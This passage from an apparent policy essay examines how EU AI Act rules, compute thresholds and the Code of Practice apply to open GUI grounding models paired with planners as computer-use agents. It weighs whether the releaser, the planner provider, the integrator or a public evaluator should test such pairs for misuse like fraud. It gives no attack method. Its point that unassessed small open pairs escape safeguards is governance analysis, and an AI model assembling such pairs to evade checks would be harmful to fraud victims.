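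If duties applied only when a grounding model was advertised with a planner, a developer could avoid them by publishing click scores and never mentioning a planner. H Company named no planner when it announced Holo1.5, but it still advertised the models for use in agents, presenting them as a foundation for computer-use agents and claiming that every such agent needs a strong localization model.

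The European Commission takes a similar approach to whole AI systems. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 bases a system's intended purpose on its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't rule out high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended. The guidance doesn't cover a grounding model on its own, but the same reasoning would stop a developer from avoiding responsibility by being vague about the model's purpose.

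There are other combinations to foresee besides agents. To build Jedi's training data, Xie and colleagues used OmniParser-v2 to mark the elements in screenshots and UI-TARS-72B to filter bad examples out of older datasets. Both releases therefore helped produce a better grounding model without being attached to a planner.

### What EU law asks of a component's supplier

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, which include many used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. If a company sells a composite agent that opens job applications in a hiring program and ranks the candidates, it is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(4) then governs its dealings with the suppliers of the agent's components.

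Under that paragraph, the provider and the supplier must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. An older copy of the text on activeMind.legal lists AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but not models. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, already interpreted "components" as including models. The version in force since 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, adds "AI model" to the list.

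But there is an exception for anyone who publishes a tool, service, process or component under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. The more natural reading is that an open grounding model can be a component, since there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models if models couldn't be components. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page, which gives the Act's explanation of the rule, also refers to "AI components other than general-purpose AI models". A strict reader could still argue that an open grounding model isn't a component and gets no exemption, because the rule doesn't list AI models as a separate exempt item. The recital encourages but doesn't require open-source developers to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

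The hiring company could therefore demand test results from a commercial supplier, but if it downloads an open grounding model, it will probably have to do the testing itself. It has until 2 December 2027 to prepare, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to that date. The duties for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, as Mayer Brown sets out.

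Article 25(2) applies when somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This would help a company adapting a commercial computer-use agent for recruitment. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

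These rules help companies that are trying to comply. Someone who assembles an agent to commit fraud won't ask a supplier for documentation, so Article 25 does little to get anyone to assess misuse.

### Whether Jedi-7B reaches the general-purpose thresholds

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

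Grounding models write their coordinates as text, so they may meet the second part, but a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks well is not general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that transcribes speech, which is outside the rules even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations. A model that can only turn descriptions into coordinates would be in much the same position. Holo1.5's status is less clear, because H Company also trained it to answer questions about the screen, such as whether the user is signed in.

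Most grounding models are built on somebody else's general model, so the rule for modifiers matters more. The Commission regards a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as a sign of such a change. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ floating-point operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is in the systemic-risk class.

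The Commission's formula for computation is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the training time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip and $U$ the share of that speed actually achieved. Xie and colleagues trained Jedi-7B for about 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds, on 64 Nvidia H100s. The Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. With the chips running at full speed throughout, so that $U = 1$, the total is

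$$64 \times 108{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{21}$$

Real training never sustains peak speed. At the 50% that the Commission assumes in its own H100 example, the figure is 3.4 × 10²¹. Even the higher figure is far below every fixed threshold:

| Threshold | Operations | Jedi-7B's training as a share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 6.8% |
| Modifier, when the original's computation is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 21% |
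| Presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.07% |

The main test for modifiers is whether training Jedi took more than a third of the computation used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. For large language models, the Commission approximates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that formula, Jedi would exceed the threshold only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B had been trained on fewer than about 490 billion tokens. The smaller language models in the Commission's examples were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion, so Jedi is almost certainly below this threshold too.

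The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of what the training changed. On OSWorld-G, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 31.4% and Jedi-7B scores 54.1%. A regulator could call that a significant change in capability, since the one-third rule is only indicative. But the change is confined to one skill, and the European Commission expects in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will stay outside the provider rules.

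A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data, but does not have to test the model with a planner. A free and open-source release can remove much of the documentation duty. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

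Two US state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set an even higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California counts the original training as well as the fine-tuning, but a model with seven billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would still reach only about 1.5% of the threshold.

### What the Code of Practice asks about integration

The clearest official statement that developers should consider combinations is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which applies to much larger models. Providers can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, but only those whose models have systemic risk need this chapter. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below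 that threshold.

Signatories accept that a risk assessment should include, where reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and "other software into which the model may be integrated". It should also include the computing resources available when the model runs. For an agent, this could mean enough compute for GTA1 to generate eight proposals at each step or for Agent S3 to make ten attempts at each task. A grounding model fits the description of other software well. Cua and Simular publish instructions for attaching one to a hosted planner, so a planner's developer could hardly call the combination unforeseeable.

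The Code also expects signatories to update their assessments as the market changes. Samwald and colleagues suggest that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market and forecast general trends. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set time or when a model gains new ways to act. They also review their whole safety framework at least once a year, considering how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. A planner's developer that followed these steps carefully would notice a much better open grounding model and try it with the planner.

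The chapter covers only systemic risks, which are those large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market, so a signatory could assess them properly without ever looking at ordinary fraud. It also applies to very few companies. Its drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

The models in the local agents described earlier can therefore all fall below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. By the Commission's formula, a planner with 27 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, while the most heavily trained examples in the guidelines used 36 trillion. If Qwen3.8-27B was trained on fewer than 62 trillion, neither model in the pair that completed over 70% of OSWorld-Verified is presumed to carry systemic risk. The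 thresholds apply to each model separately, and adding GTA1-7B's training operations to the planner's would barely change the total.

### What developers publish with a grounding model

Without a legal duty to assess the combination, much depends on what developers choose to test and report. The developers of Jedi and GTA1 both tested their models with planners as well as measuring click scores, though the Jedi experiments used only ordinary tasks.

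Xie and colleagues discuss safety in a narrow sense. They argue that a model which rejects impossible instructions makes for "safer, more robust interactions", which protects the person running the agent. In their limitations section, they write about gathering more data and name no risk of misuse. They also propose building programs on top of Jedi that explore software as a person would, "with or without specific purposes", to collect further training data. So they had considered combining their grounding model with something that decides where to go, though as a research tool.

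H Company's announcement of Holo1.5 includes results for locating elements and answering questions, but no test with a planner. It doesn't mention misuse, and it closes with the aim of "fostering trust and adoption of this technology". The company may have covered these subjects elsewhere. A buyer or regulator who read only the announcement would learn that Holo1.5 locates elements better than its rivals, but not what agents could do with it.

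The announcement also gives no licence terms, although it calls the models both open-source and open-weight. The difference matters in EU law because, to qualify for the exemptions for general-purpose models, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A developer can therefore offer a model for free download and still not qualify.

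### Making the releaser responsible

The developer of the grounding model is the only party that can act before the weights become public. It also knows the model best, and testing is affordable. One pass through 361 OSWorld tasks costs about $260 at the $0.72 per run that Simular's researchers reported for Agent S3. Comparing a new grounding model with an old one under two planners would take four passes, or roughly $1,040. Training Jedi-7B took 1,920 chip-hours, which would cost $3,840 at an assumed $2 an hour. Testing on harmful tasks would cost more, since people would have to design the tasks and keep the agent away from real victims, but a group able to train the model could probably afford it.

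The main objection is that this makes the developer responsible for something it doesn't control. The developer can't make anyone's planner refuse, and a better planner may change the result a month after release. A burdensome duty could also discourage university groups from publishing at all, while less careful developers carried on. This is a good argument against holding the developer liable for every later use, but a weaker one against asking Savarese and colleagues to run some harmful tasks on pairs they had already built and promoted.

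### Making the planner's provider responsible

A new planner can change what every existing grounding model can be used to do, so it is efficient for the planner's provider to test the combination. The provider could learn more by testing its planner with two or three of the best open grounding models than a dozen grounding developers would by each testing older planners. If it hosts the planner, it can also use the results to improve its own safeguards. The largest providers already have teams that run such evaluations.

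However, people planning misuse can choose a planner whose developer has done none of this, such as an open one below the systemic-risk threshold. The providers with the strongest duties may also have less and less reason to test separate grounding models, because their own planners increasingly click accurately without one. Smaller open planners may benefit more from a grounding model, but they are less likely to come under the Code.

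### Making the integrator responsible

The integrator, who combines the two models, knows which ones are in use, what the prompts contain and whether the agent can run code or send email. The integrator can also test the finished product and add a confirmation step before irreversible actions. The AI Act tends to place responsibility here too, since a company that assembles a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system. Some duties only make sense for a complete agent. For example, Mayer Brown explains that under guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026, an agent that deals with people has to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, which a grounding model cannot do.

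This works for a company like UiPath, which chooses the models for its own agent, but less well for toolkits that let users choose. A toolkit that supported ten planners and eight grounding models would have 80 possible pairs, and running each pair through OSWorld once would cost about $20,800 in total at Agent S3's price. The toolkit's maker could reasonably test only the pairs it recommends, such as UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GPT-5, which Simular recommends.

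The objection is more serious for deliberate misuse, because the integrator may be the fraudster. Connecting two models can take one line of code, and a fraudster will not carry out a risk assessment before writing it.

### Giving the job to a public evaluator

A government institute or the EU's AI Office could keep a fixed set of harmful tasks and a panel of planners, including modified open ones, and test every important new grounding model with them. When a much better planner appeared, that body could retest the old grounding models with it. Its results would be comparable across developers, unlike results from companies that use different tasks and step limits. It could also track the total capability of open agents over time, which no single developer has much reason to do when each release adds only a little.

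An evaluator needs access before release to influence the decision, but the EU rules described above don't oblige the developer of a small grounding model to provide it. Publicly identifying the most capable pair could also show fraudsters what to download, so the evaluator might have to share some results only with the organisations that need to defend themselves. Evaluation methods are also immature. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects that outside evaluators of general-purpose models may use inconsistent methods at first, and it offers to work on a common approach if necessary.

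These duties are compatible. The releaser can test the pairs it advertises, large planner companies can test their planners with the leading open grounding models, and integrators can test their defaults. None of this covers pairs of small open models that nobody promotes, which a person avoiding safeguards is most likely to use. Of the four, only a public evaluator has both a reason to test those pairs and no stake in the result, so if money for public evaluation is short, it should go to testing them first.
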